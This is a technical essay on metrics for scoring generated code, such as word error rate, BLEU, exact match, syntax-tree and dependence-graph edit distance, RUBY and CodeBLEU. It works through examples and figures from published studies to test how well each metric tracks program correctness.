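The simple version still scores the correct program, C, worse than A, because it penalises a different local variable name as much as a different method name. The last column corrects this by renaming the local variables in both texts to `var1`, `var2` and so on, in order of declaration, before comparing them. Le and colleagues used the same kind of renaming to remove meaning from code. Here it removes differences that can't affect behaviour, so the correct program gets a perfect score. The model with every name wrong improves to 80% because its declared variable, `rng`, no longer counts as an error.

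Standardising names requires software that can recognise local variables, and that software may fail on badly broken code. An identifier-only rate also ignores everything else, so it needs to be reported with a second measure. For example, a model that got every identifier right but left out every semicolon would get a perfect score.

A weighted edit distance keeps all the tokens but counts errors in names more heavily. The score is the total weight of the edits divided by the total weight of the reference. If a name has a weight of three and any other token a weight of one, the checkbox reference has a total weight of 24. Candidate A scores 3/24, or 12.5%, and the program with every name wrong scores 15/24, or 62.5%. The choice of three is arbitrary, however, and a missing semicolon, which stops a program from compiling, counts a third as much as a harmless change of variable name.

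Edit similarity already gives names extra weight because it counts characters. Names make up 36% of the tokens in the checkbox program but 67% of its characters. *INSPECT* (2023), a study of what code models encode, cites an estimate that identifiers make up as much as 70% of source code, probably also measured in characters. But the weight depends on the length of the name, as with `box` and `checkBox` earlier.

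In the 2020 completion study, scoring names separately changed which model looked best. A Transformer predicted 71.0% of all Java tokens correctly, compared with 67.2% for the subword model. On identifiers alone, the subword model led, 43.7% to 40.9%. The order also reversed in TypeScript.

Li and Merrill found a similar effect when they compared how well small language models predict text. A Transformer and a purely recurrent network had nearly the same average loss (a measure of prediction error), especially late in training. The recurrent network was better at predicting content words that didn't repeat an earlier phrase, but worse at completing repeated phrases. Most tokens are easy for any reasonable model, so including them in the average makes the differences on hard tokens look smaller.

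Word error rate has an advantage over BLEU-4 because its calculation produces a list of errors, such as `getGraphics` in place of `getHeight`. Anyone can sort that list into names, keywords and punctuation to see how many tokens of each kind are wrong. For the program with every name wrong, the list would show five substitutions, all in names, and no insertions or deletions.

However, papers normally report only the total word error rate, as Li and colleagues did. The list of edits can also mislead when the structure is wrong. Every name in candidate B is correct, but six of the eight edits that turn it into the reference involve a name. Sorting errors by type is most reliable when a model gets the structure largely right, which is the kind of model the premise describes.

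## Exact match and the problem of a single reference

Exact match is the share of candidates identical to their references. If it compares the same tokens as word error rate, the matching candidates are those with a word error rate of zero. Every other candidate counts as a miss, however close it is to its reference, so candidates A, B and C score no better than an empty file.

A single wrong token makes a snippet fail exact match, so long snippets are much harder to match than short ones. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would reproduce 87% of 14-token snippets exactly but only 37% of 100-token ones. Its word error rate would be about 1% at both lengths.

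### Reliable matches, unreliable mismatches

Identical code in the same place does the same thing, so a candidate that matches a correct reference is correct. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, explain this for SQL, the language for querying databases. Two queries that match exactly return the same result on every possible database, including any used for testing. But queries can agree on a test database and differ on another, and they can agree on every database without matching exactly. Exact match therefore has almost no false positives (wrong candidates that pass) but can have many false negatives (correct candidates that fail).

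The few false positives come from faulty references. One reference query in Spider, a widely used set of questions with SQL answers, searches for cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000. The limits are reversed, so the query finds nothing. Exact match would pass a model that made the same mistake and fail one that wrote the query correctly. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), a benchmark for code generation, takes its references from a collection of more than 13 million solutions to programming problems. Many were wrong, so the benchmark uses only the ones that passed every test.

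Exact match can count correct code as wrong because of trivial differences. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) gives the example of `if (a > b)` and `if (b < a)`, which mean the same but don't match.

How often exact match rejects a correct answer depends on the task. *Less Is More* (2026) tested models that write queries for static analysis, the examination of a program without running it. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the queries directly, 26.7% matched the reference and 43.3% returned the same result. Nearly a quarter of the queries that failed exact match therefore gave the right answer, though a few may have done so by luck.

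The share was smaller in code completion. *Enhancing Project-Specific Code Completion by Inferring Internal API Information* (2025) examined 50 completions that had failed exact match and found that three (6%) were equivalent to the reference. In one, the model had left out argument names that Python makes optional. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier argument that completion leaves a model little freedom.

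### Normalisation

Researchers can reduce false negatives by normalising both texts (rewriting them in a standard form) before comparing them. Each normalisation rule has to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, or exact match loses its main strength, which is that matching programs behave the same way.

The simplest rule standardises white space. *Syntax Is Not Enough* (2025) reports on a small model for repairing code that matched none of its ten test cases. In one of them it had correctly identified the block of code to remove, and missed an exact match because of formatting. In Java, extra space between tokens is harmless. In Python, indentation determines which statements belong to a loop:

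```python
for x in items:
    total += x
return total
```

If a model indents the last line to match the one above it, the function returns after adding only the first item. A rule that deleted all white space would count the two versions as identical.

Comparing syntax trees, the nested constructs that a parser finds in code, is a safer way to ignore differences in formatting. *Adapting Knowledge Prompt Tuning for Enhanced Automated Program Repair* (2025) counts repairs with the same syntax tree as the reference separately from exact matches, because a bug can have more than one correct fix.

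Renaming the variables in both texts in order, as in the previous section, can remove differences in names. *Out of the BLEU* also suggests this, and *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) does it in the part of its measure that compares data flow. *CodeBLEU* illustrates the problem with a correct function that differs from its reference only in the name of a local variable. The paper's text gives the function's BLEU score as 75.71, but the figure caption gives it as 68.14.

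With this rule, candidate C matches the reference exactly, while A and B still fail, which is the right result for all three. The rule has to be limited to local variables. If it also renamed methods, `getHeight` and `getGraphics` would both become `method1`, and candidate A would pass.

*Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026), a study of tools that revise code, uses a looser rule than exact match. A candidate passes if it contains every change in the reference revision, even if it makes others. A candidate that adds the required check for a missing value but also deletes an unrelated error-handling block would pass, although the deletion might break the program. A correct revision that needed fewer changes than the reference would still fail.

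### Database queries as sets of clauses

SQL has the most developed normalisation, because the order of many parts of a query doesn't matter. *Spider* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset of that name, splits each query into clauses and compares their contents as sets. A query that selects `name, age` therefore matches one that selects `age, name`.

The Spider measure also ignores the values in a query, so a query for dogs under 10 matches a query for dogs under 5. Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024), in *ETM*, found that the scoring software causes further false positives because it ignores the conditions for joining two tables, most uses of `DISTINCT` (which removes duplicates), and the number after `LIMIT`. A query for the two latest transcript dates therefore matches a query for the latest one.

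Even with these loose rules, clause matching rejected some correct queries. Zhong and colleagues fixed the fault in how it handled joins, then checked its results for 21 systems by running the systems' queries on many artificial databases. Clause matching had a false negative rate of 2.5% on average and 8.1% at worst. One system was right on 61% of questions, but clause matching underestimated its accuracy by 8% and ranked it below five less accurate systems.

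Ascoli and colleagues examined clause matching and the usual alternative, which compares the results of the generated and reference queries on one database. They found larger errors when these measures were applied to the output of newer language models, whose style varies more. False positive rates reached 23.0% and false negative rates 28.9%. Their own measure converts queries into a common form using a list of rules, some of which apply only if the database meets a condition. For example, `count(dog_id)` and `count(*)` are equivalent only if every dog has an ID, which the software checks in the database definition. This measure reduced the two rates to 0.3% and 2.7%. No list of rules can remove every error, because no algorithm can decide in all cases whether two SQL queries are equivalent.

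### High BLEU, few exact repairs

Exact match and BLEU can give very different impressions of the same model. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues reported both scores for two older models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on repairing faulty Java functions and translating Java into C#.

| Task and model | BLEU-4 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Repair, CodeBERT | 91.07 | 5.16% |
| Repair, GraphCodeBERT | 91.31 | 9.1% |
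| Translation, CodeBERT | 79.92 | 59.0% |
| Translation, GraphCodeBERT | 80.58 | 59.4% |

The models look better at repair than at translation when measured by BLEU, but far better at translation when measured by exact match. This is because a faulty function and its repaired version are nearly the same text. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) notes the same overlap in data from code review, where a model revises code in response to a reviewer's comments.

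Suppose a 100-token function has one wrong token in the middle, and a model asked to fix it returns it unchanged. If no n-gram repeats, the output gets a BLEU-4 of 97.4, a word error rate of 1% and an exact match of 0. With three wrong tokens far apart, the scores are 92.3, 3% and 0. A BLEU-4 of about 91 or a word error rate of a few percent could therefore come from a model that had repaired nothing.

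The results for the two repair models also show that BLEU changes little with success on this task. GraphCodeBERT scored only 0.24 BLEU points higher than CodeBERT, but it reproduced about 600 of the 6,545 reference repairs, while CodeBERT reproduced about 340. Exact match probably understates both models' success, since some of their other repairs may have been correct.

Scoring the unrepaired input as a baseline would expose the problem. Another approach is to measure how much the model changed. *Consistent or Sensitive?* compares the number of tokens changed by the model with the number changed in the reference, for candidates that contain all the required edits. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) uses token edit distance for a similar purpose, for reasons relevant to the case for word error rate. In two examples, OpenAI's o4-mini fixed the bug with a small patch but renamed some nearby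 variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. A version of CodeBLEU rated the rewrite as the smaller change because long runs of tokens survived in it, while edit distance more sensibly rated the patch as smaller. The examples were chosen because the two measures disagreed, and they concern the size of a repair, not whether it works, but they do favour edit distance for measuring size.

### Adding a second reference

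Li and colleagues were mistaken to contrast a single-reference word error rate with a multiple-reference BLEU, but the contrast has some historical basis. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues modelled their measure on word error rate but adapted it to allow several reference translations and different word orders. BLEU counts matches for an n-gram up to the highest number of times it occurs in any one reference, and its brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the candidate.

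Papineni and colleagues also tested BLEU with a single reference, choosing one of four reference translations at random for each of 40 news stories. The systems kept the same ranking, so the researchers concluded that one reference per sentence could be enough for a large test set if the references came from more than one translator. The score still depended on the number of references. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same human translator scored 34.68 against four references and 25.71 against two.

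Word error rate can also use more than one reference. The simplest method is to score the candidate against each reference and keep the lowest result. Speech researchers have reason to use several references because two people often transcribe the same recording differently in ways that may not matter to a reader, as *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (2024) points out. For languages without a standard spelling, Ali, Magdy and colleagues (2015) asked five people to transcribe each piece of speech and accepted a word if any of the five had written it.

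Suppose the checkbox program has a second reference, identical to the first except that it names the variable `box`. The table adds a candidate, D, that mixes the two references. It declares `box` but then calls `obj.getHeight()`, so it doesn't compile. The scores with two references use BLEU's standard method for multiple references and the lower of the two word error rates.

| Candidate | BLEU-4, one reference | BLEU-4, two references | WER, one reference | WER, two references |
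|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong method) | 78.3 | 78.3 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| B (statements swapped) | 86.5 | 86.5 | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| C (correct) | 63.0 | 100 | 14.3% | 0% |
| D (mixed names) | 85.6 | 100 | 7.1% | 7.1% |

Adding the second reference corrects candidate C's score on both measures and leaves the scores of A and B unchanged, so the number of references is no reason to prefer word error rate to BLEU.

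Candidate D shows that the method of combining references matters more. Its two variable names are seven tokens apart, so no run of four tokens contains both. Every n-gram in D therefore occurs in one reference or the other, and D gets a perfect BLEU-4 even though it doesn't compile. Scoring it against each reference separately and keeping the better result gives 85.6. Word error rate can fail in the same way. If the references are combined word by word, as in Ali and colleagues' method, D's word error rate is zero.

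*A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction* (Klinger, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods for a relative of BLEU that scores corrected sentences. Pooling the n-grams gives credit for wording that occurs in any reference, while keeping the best single score requires the candidate to resemble one complete reference. With a third method, averaging, adding a reference can lower a score. Candidate C copies the second reference exactly, but its average BLEU-4 would be 81.5. Keeping the best score seems the safest of the three methods for code, because the parts of a program have to agree with each other.

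However, extra references are an inefficient way to deal with names. If a function has ten local variables and each has just two reasonable names, it needs 1,024 references. Renaming the variables by order of appearance needs only one reference, and it also rejects candidate D, whose two names would become `var1` and `var2`.

### Unique answers in decompilation

Even if both measures can use several references, decompilation might need only one, since each program has only one original source file. But compilation erases more than variable names. If `limit` is a whole number, the standard Java compiler produces the same instructions for these two fragments:

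```java
int seconds = 60 * 60;
while (seconds > limit) { seconds--; }
```

```java
int s = 3600;
for ( ; s > limit ; ) { s -= 1; }
```

The compiler does the multiplication at compile time, uses one instruction for both ways of subtracting 1, and turns both loops into the same test and jump. It also discards the variable's name, as it does in candidate C. If the first version is the reference and the model writes the second, the word error rate is 11/18, or 61.1%. No run of three tokens matches, so BLEU-4 without smoothing is zero.

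A model can still make a good guess at the original because programmers have habits. Li and colleagues cite two systems that predict names and other details missing from compiled programs. But a reasonable guess can differ from the original.

This difficulty did not appear in the 2019 dataset because the template fixed nearly every choice that compilation erases, including the name `obj`. Suppose the template had used `obj` in a random half of the programs and `box` in the other half. The bytecode would not show which name the original program used. On programs like the checkbox example, a model that always wrote `obj` and otherwise matched the reference would have an exact match of 50% and a word error rate of 7.1%, even though all its programs would be correct.

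A stricter test, suited to decompilation, would compile the candidate with the original compiler and compare the instructions with the original bytecode. This is exact match after the compiler has normalised the source. It would accept candidate C and the second loop above, and reject A, B and D. It would also reject `if (b < a)` where the original had `if (a > b)`, because the compiler loads the two values in the order they are written. That seems fair, since the model could have recovered the order from the bytecode.

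### When one reference is enough

One reference works well when the task leaves few choices open. *Out of the BLEU* describes a dataset of Python classes for cards in the game Hearthstone. Nearly every class has the same outline and exactly two methods. Another of its datasets, CoNaLa, is much more varied, even though it consists mostly of single lines that answer programmers' questions. Short code therefore doesn't always have fewer correct versions than long code.

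A researcher can also design the task to leave the model fewer choices. In a second system tested in *Less Is More*, the model only fills in a structured specification, which a fixed program converts into exactly one query. The gap between exact match and correct results was smaller for this system.

Whether one reference is enough for assembly code or markup depends on the task. Turning machine code into assembly mostly means looking up the name of each instruction, so one reference is enough once the formatting is standard. Assembly written from a description can vary much more, because different instructions can do the same job. Similarly, a model that converts a printed page into HTML has to reproduce a fixed text with a fairly small set of tags, while one that designs a page from a description could produce many acceptable results.

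Programs written from a description need the most references. Nogueira and colleagues score each program with CodeBLEU against every available solution and keep the highest result. They recommend using at least three solutions per problem in each programming language, and leaving CodeBLEU out if there are fewer. They acknowledge that a correct program can still lose points if it uses an algorithm or data structure that none of the references use. Scoring only the incorrect programs would avoid this, but each model would then be scored on a different set of problems, the ones it had failed.

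Evidence from translation suggests that extra references help only sometimes. In *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020) generated additional references with a paraphrasing model, which generally improved BLEU's agreement with human judgement. *Machine Translation Weekly 38* (2020), a blog post, describes an experiment with human translations and paraphrases in which using several references together didn't help. According to the post, good systems all score so highly against several references that the scores barely separate them. Single references worked better, but the result depended on which one the researchers chose.

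Research on speech has found another problem with single references. Sedukhin and Kostin (2026), in *asr_eval*, relabelled a popular set of Russian recordings to list every acceptable wording, and tracked a model's scores as they trained it further on the same dataset. The scores changed differently under the old and new labels, even after they normalised the old ones. They concluded that the model was partly learning the transcribers' habits, which made it appear to improve more than it had. A code model trained further on one project could likewise raise its score by learning to write `obj` where that project's programmers do, without getting more programs right.

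## Edit distance on syntax trees and program graphs

Word error rate and BLEU-4 treat a program as a sequence of tokens, such as names, brackets and semicolons, so the program's structure affects the scores only through token order. A compiler parses the text into a syntax tree, where each node is a construct such as a loop, a call or an addition, and the nodes below it are its parts. Comparing these trees should measure structure more directly. Comparing graphs of how statements depend on each other should come even closer to measuring behaviour.

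### Tree edit distance

Suppose the reference is `(a + b) * c` and a model leaves out the brackets. Two of seven tokens are missing, so the word error rate is 28.6%. The brackets themselves don't appear in an abstract syntax tree, but they determine its shape:

```text
(a + b) * c          a + b * c

     *                   +
    / \                 / \
   +   c               a   *
  / \                     / \
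 a   b                   b   c
```

Tree edit distance is the smallest number of node edits that turns one tree into the other. *ASSESS* (2025), a framework for comparing formal mathematical statements, gives the three standard edits. Deleting a node attaches its children to its parent in the same order, inserting a node does the reverse, and relabelling changes a node's label. The left-hand tree needs three edits to become the right-hand one:

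1. Delete the `+`, so that `a`, `b` and `c` all hang from the `*`.
2. Relabel the `*` as `+`.
3. Insert a new `*` between the top node and `b` and `c`.

If the reference were `a + (b * c)`, leaving out the same two brackets would not change the result, because multiplication is done before addition. The trees would be identical and the tree edit distance would be zero, but the word error rate would still be 28.6%.

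The algorithm resembles the one for token sequences, but it compares forests (rows of trees) instead of the beginnings of two texts. If v and w are the top nodes of the rightmost trees in forests F and G, then:

```text
D(F, G) = the smallest of:
    D(F without v, G) + 1               delete v
    D(F, G without w) + 1               insert w
    D(trees below v, trees below w)
      + D(trees left of v, trees left of w)
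      + cost                            pair v with w

cost = 0 if the labels match, 1 if not
```

If one forest is empty, the distance is the number of nodes in the other. Zhang and Shasha published a classic version of the algorithm in 1989. *TIDE* (2026) computes tree edit distance with a 2015 successor, APTED, to keep a collection of generated programs varied. APTED's running time can grow with the cube of the number of nodes, while the running time for token sequences grows with the square of their length. *Practical Threshold-based Tree Edit Distance Lower-Bounds* (2026) cites a theoretical method that takes less than cubic time when all edits have equal weight.

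### The checkbox program as a tree

A simplified tree for the checkbox program has nine nodes:

```text
block
├─ declaration
│  ├─ JCheckBox
│  ├─ obj
│  └─ new
│     └─ JCheckBox
└─ call
   ├─ obj
   └─ getHeight
```

Candidate A needs one relabelling and candidate C needs two. Candidate B needs six edits: three to delete the nodes of the call and three to insert them again before the declaration. The similarity score is one minus the distance divided by the number of nodes in the larger tree. In the last column, relabelling does not count as an edit, so only the shape of the tree matters.

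| Candidate | WER | Tree edits | Tree similarity | Tree similarity, free relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong method) | 7.1% | 1 | 88.9% | 100% |
| B (statements swapped) | 57.1% | 6 | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| C (correct, variable renamed) | 14.3% | 2 | 77.8% | 100% |

Edit distance on the syntax tree ranks the examples in the same order as word error rate. Ignoring labels corrects the score for the renamed variable but also gives the wrong method a perfect score, so using a syntax tree doesn't solve the problem of names.

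Some versions add a fourth edit, moving a node together with everything below it, which would reduce candidate B's distance from six to one. *Clustering MOOC Programming Solutions to Diversify Their Presentation to Students* (2024) uses GumTree, a tool that counts moves, but takes the size of a moved block into account. Giving moves a low weight has the same drawback here as in translation edit rate.

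### Program dependence graphs

A program dependence graph has a node for each statement and two kinds of arrow. A data arrow runs from a statement that produces a value to a statement that uses it. A control arrow runs from a condition to a statement whose execution depends on it.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CSSG*, illustrate the advantage with two short programs:

```text
x = 1                x = 1
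y = x + 1            y = x + 1
z = x + 1            z = y + 1
```

The programs give `z` different values, but their trees have the same shape. The data arrow into the last statement comes from `x = 1` in the first program's graph and from `y = x + 1` in the second's. Graph edit distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions of nodes and arrows, so it is two here, one for deleting an arrow and one for adding another.

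The graph also leaves out distinctions that don't matter. Two independent statements have no arrow between them, so swapping them doesn't change the graph. Local variable names are unnecessary too, because the arrows link each use of a variable to the statement that set it.

For the checkbox program, a minimal graph has two nodes, the creation of the checkbox and the call to `getHeight`, joined by one data arrow. If the node labels keep method names but omit local variable names, candidate C's graph is identical to the reference's. Candidate A's graph needs one relabelling, and candidate B's lacks the arrow because its call comes before the declaration. When the edit distance is divided by the combined size of the two graphs, the similarity is about 83% for A, slightly lower for B, whose graph is smaller, and 100% for C. This comparison ranks the correct program, C, first without requiring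 its variables to be renamed.

Exact graph edit distance is NP-hard. Unlike a tree, a graph doesn't fix the order of a node's children, so in principle any node in one graph could correspond to any node in the other. Two ten-node graphs allow more than 3.6 million complete pairings. Software therefore approximates the distance. *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools* (2021) uses a greedy method, which settles one pairing at a time, while Lu and colleagues allow only nodes with matching labels to be paired. *GRAIL* (2025) uses language models to write programs that approximate the distance.

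Trees and graphs also require code that a program can analyse. A missing bracket counts as one error in the word error rate, but it may prevent a strict parser from producing a tree. Building a graph requires more information, such as which declaration each name refers to.

### The Java-to-C# study

*Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, by Ngoc Tran and colleagues, tested all these levels of comparison against a programmer's judgement. Tran and colleagues trained and tested three translation models on 34,209 pairs of methods from nine open-source projects that developers had ported from Java to C#. The model lpSMT translates phrases of code as if they were prose, mppSMT translates one syntactic unit at a time and assembles the results, and GNMT is Google's neural translation system.

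For each model, they sampled 375 methods at random. A developer with more than eight years' experience in both languages compared each output with the Java original and the human C# version, then rated it from 0 to 4. A 4 meant that the output did the same thing as the reference. Lower scores reflected how willing the developer was to reuse the code: 3 for code worth fixing, 2 for undecided, 1 for code not worth fixing although parts were usable, and 0 for useless code.

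The table shows how well each measure's scores correlated with these ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Token edit similarity is edit similarity counted in tokens instead of characters, so it is closely related to word error rate.

| Model | BLEU | Token edit similarity | Tree similarity | Graph similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mppSMT | 0.523 | 0.549 | 0.820 | 0.910 |
| lpSMT | 0.570 | 0.533 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
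| GNMT | 0.658 | 0.692 | 0.734 | 0.927 |

Token edit similarity did slightly better than BLEU for two models and slightly worse for the third, averaging 0.591 compared with BLEU's 0.584. This is more direct evidence on Li and colleagues' claim than anything in their paper, and it shows no clear advantage for word error rate.

Poor tokenising may have made both text measures perform worse. In one example, the study counts `IsSimilar(` in the output as one token but `IsSimilar (` in the reference as two, because of the space before the bracket. The same output uses a counting loop where the reference steps through the items directly. The developer gave the output full marks, but its BLEU score was only 0.4 out of 1. The two versions have equivalent dependence graphs.

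The ratings have weaknesses too. They all come from one person, so there is no way to check whether another developer would agree. That person made 2,250 ratings in about 45 hours, or about 72 seconds each, which is little time to compare three versions of a method. The scale also combines behaviour with repair effort.

### Outputs that could not be compared

The tree and graph figures cover only the outputs from which the software could build a tree or graph:

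| Model | Outputs rated | Comparable as trees | Comparable as graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| mppSMT | 375 | 292 (78%) | 239 (64%) |
| lpSMT | 375 | 123 (33%) | 75 (20%) |
| GNMT | 375 | 155 (41%) | 128 (34%) |

Unlike measures that require valid syntax, BLEU and token edit similarity scored every output, including broken code, on which they are likely to be inaccurate. One lpSMT output had an opening brace in the middle of a call to a parent class's constructor. It couldn't compile, but its BLEU score was 0.673.

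The correlations for trees and graphs therefore can't be compared directly with those for text. A fair test could, for example, apply all four measures to the same 75 lpSMT outputs, but Tran and colleagues don't report one. The excluded outputs may not explain the whole difference between the correlations. Still, a graph measure that can score only a fifth of a model's output can't replace word error rate, even if it works well on that fifth.

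### Reordered outputs

Tran and colleagues also tested BLEU's sensitivity to code order by rearranging mppSMT's outputs without changing their BLEU scores, a method they adapted from translation research. If the reference is `A B C D`, the outputs `A B E C D` and `C D E A B` contain the same matching n-grams, so they get the same BLEU score. But if the letters stand for steps in handling a file, the second output might close the file before opening it.

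The average BLEU score stayed the same, while the mean rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.62. The paper describes this as a drop of nearly two levels, but on a scale from 0 to 4 it is about one. Outputs that match their references perfectly have no mismatch at which to cut them, so they stay intact, which probably kept the mean rating from falling further.

The study doesn't report token edit similarity for this test, but word error rate would clearly have detected the change. In the example with letters, `A B E C D` has one extra token, so its word error rate is 25%. `C D E A B` needs five edits, so its rate is 125%. This sensitivity to order is an advantage over BLEU, and it supports Li and colleagues' argument about order. But the researchers scrambled these outputs deliberately, and on the models' ordinary outputs the advantage was too small or too rare to raise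 the correlation much.

### RUBY

To get the benefits of graphs without discarding most outputs, Tran and colleagues combined the measures in a new one, RUBY:

```text
RUBY = graph similarity          if both graphs can be built
       tree similarity           if not, but both trees can be built
       token edit similarity     otherwise
```

RUBY can score every output, so it can be compared fairly with BLEU. Its correlations with the ratings were 0.815 for mppSMT, 0.747 for lpSMT and 0.764 for GNMT, an average of 0.775. The reordering lowered its mean score by 0.258, and it ranked the three models in the same order as the developer did.

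For lpSMT, RUBY's correlation was surprisingly high at 0.747, compared with 0.533 for token edit similarity alone, even though RUBY must have fallen back on token edit similarity for 252 of the 375 outputs. Part of the gain may come from the fallback itself, because RUBY divides tree and graph edits by the combined size of the two versions, but token edits by the length of the longer one. Ten edits between two versions of size 100 therefore give 0.95 for a tree or graph and 0.90 for text. Code that parses thus scores higher for the same number of edits, and a programmer would usually rate it higher too.

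This also makes individual scores hard to interpret. If a model fixes a missing bracket, its output may be scored on the graph scale instead of the text scale, and the score can change by much more or less than one token's worth.

### CodeBLEU

CodeBLEU, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds structure to BLEU instead of replacing it. It is a weighted average of four scores, each with a default weight of one quarter:

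```text
CodeBLEU = 0.25 × BLEU-4
         + 0.25 × keyword-weighted match
         + 0.25 × syntax match
         + 0.25 × data-flow match
```

The keyword-weighted match counts single tokens and gives keywords five times the weight of other tokens. The syntax match removes the leaves of both trees, which hold the names, and calculates the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. The data-flow match records where each variable's value comes from, renames the variables in order, and calculates the share of the reference's data-flow links that also occur in the candidate.

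The data-flow part can catch errors that the others miss. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a function that should return `y` returns `x`. BLEU is 95.47 and the syntax match is 100, but the data flow differs.

Applying these rules by hand to the simplified checkbox tree gives:

| Candidate | BLEU-4 | Keyword-weighted | Syntax | Data flow | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong method) | 78.3 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 | 93.2 |
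| B (statements swapped) | 86.5 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 77.9 |
| C (correct) | 63.0 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 | 88.0 |

CodeBLEU improves on BLEU-4 by moving the program that doesn't compile from first place to last, but it still ranks the wrong method (A) above the correct program (C). The two structural parts give A and C the same score, so the order depends on the two text parts, which penalise two changed tokens more than one. Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1 for each text part and 0.4 for each structural part. Those weights narrow the gap, to about 97 for A and 95 for C, but don't change the order.

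To validate the measure, Ren and colleagues had ten people familiar with Java and C# rate outputs from 1 to 5. The outputs came from 50 examples for each of three tasks: writing Java from a description, translating Java into C#, and repairing Java. They correlated each system's average rating with its score on the measure.

| Measure | Description to code (4 systems) | Translation (4 systems) | Repair (3 systems) |
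|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| Syntax match alone | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.967 |

These correlations look far higher than those in the Java-to-C# study, but each is based on only three or four points. At the usual 5% significance level, a correlation has to reach about 0.95 with four points, or 0.997 with three, to be distinguishable from chance. BLEU, exact match, CodeBLEU and the ratings also all gave the same ranking of the systems on every task. The experiment therefore offers almost no evidence that CodeBLEU is better than BLEU, and it didn't include word error rate.

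CodeBLEU nevertheless became popular. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, found 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used it for evaluation, more than used any of the three other code metrics they counted. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* recommends ordinary BLEU-4 instead, partly because standard software makes its scores easier to reproduce.

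Dristi and Dwyer also tested whether CodeBLEU measures what code does or how it looks. They took 1,000 pairs of slow and fast programs that behave identically, so an ideal measure of behaviour would give every pair the same score. CodeBLEU correlated at 0.87 with surface similarity, which they defined as the average of a text edit similarity and a tree similarity. In another test, equivalent pairs averaged a CodeBLEU of 0.49, while programs with a small change that altered their behaviour scored 0.97 against the originals. The test deliberately used misleading pairs, but small changes that break a program are also common in generated code. Dristi and Dwyer add that *Out of the BLEU* found that RUBY and CodeBLEU both agree poorly with human judgement.

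### Newer tree and graph measures

*Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance* (Song, Lothritz and colleagues, 2024) extended a measure called TSED from database queries to general programming languages. TSED calculates tree similarity as in the checkbox table above, with a minimum score of zero. Its parser, tree-sitter, can usually build a tree even from code with syntax errors, which reduces the selection problem in the Java-to-C# study. Song and colleagues had no parsing failures in six languages. TSED took at most about six times as long as BLEU, so speed wasn't a serious obstacle.

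They checked whether TSED could predict which of GPT-3.5's programs gave the right results. For each measure, they chose a threshold and treated every program that scored above it as correct. The last column is a baseline, the accuracy of calling every program correct, which equals the share that gave the right results.

| Language | TSED | BLEU | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 60.6% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
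| Java | 65.0% | 57.6% | 65.5% |
| JavaScript | 60.0% | 52.7% | 68.1% |
| TypeScript | 58.2% | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Ruby | 53.1% | 44.9% | 64.3% |
| Kotlin | 68.2% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

TSED was more accurate than BLEU in every language except Python, but it beat the baseline only in Kotlin. The comparison is a little unfair, because the thresholds were apparently not chosen for accuracy alone. Even so, the similarity between a program's tree and the reference's was little help in deciding whether the program worked.

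TSED scores from different papers are not always comparable. Song and colleagues give relabelling a node full weight, whereas the version in *From Interface to Inference* (2026) gives it zero weight, as in the last column of the earlier checkbox table. *Code Roulette* (2025) puts TSED to a more suitable use, measuring how much a model's code changes when a request is reworded. It found BLEU a poor signal for this and cautions that TSED measures syntax, not behaviour.

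Lu and colleagues tested their graph measure, CSSG, on almost 27,000 sets of contest solutions in C++, Python and Java. Each set had two correct solutions and one incorrect solution to the same problem. A good measure should give the two correct solutions a higher similarity score than a correct and an incorrect one. Lu and colleagues reported the difference between these scores in standard deviations, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The average differences were 0.040 for BLEU, 0.063 for CodeBLEU, 0.123 for TSED and 0.161 for CSSG.

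The measures fall in the order the theory predicts, from text to trees to graphs, but all the differences are tiny. If the scores follow a bell curve, 0.161 means that a correct pair gets the higher score about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Java, the figure for the graph measure was only 0.046. Two correct solutions may use different algorithms, while an incorrect one may differ from a correct one by a single comparison. A better representation of the code can't solve this problem if there is only one reference.

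How a measure compares trees can matter as much as whether it uses them. In *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, Ebrahim and Joy (2026) tested several measures on pairs of Java programs, some of them copied and disguised. On one set of 911 pairs, CodeBLEU's syntax match ranked a copied pair above an independent one 89% of the time, compared with 72% for TSED and 77% for CodeBLEU's n-gram part. The syntax match counts shared subtrees wherever they occur, so moving a function lowers the score only slightly. TSED performed poorly when the copier had reordered statements or wrapped code in new functions. The study tested for shared origin, not correctness, and tolerance of reordering is less desirable when the new order breaks the program.

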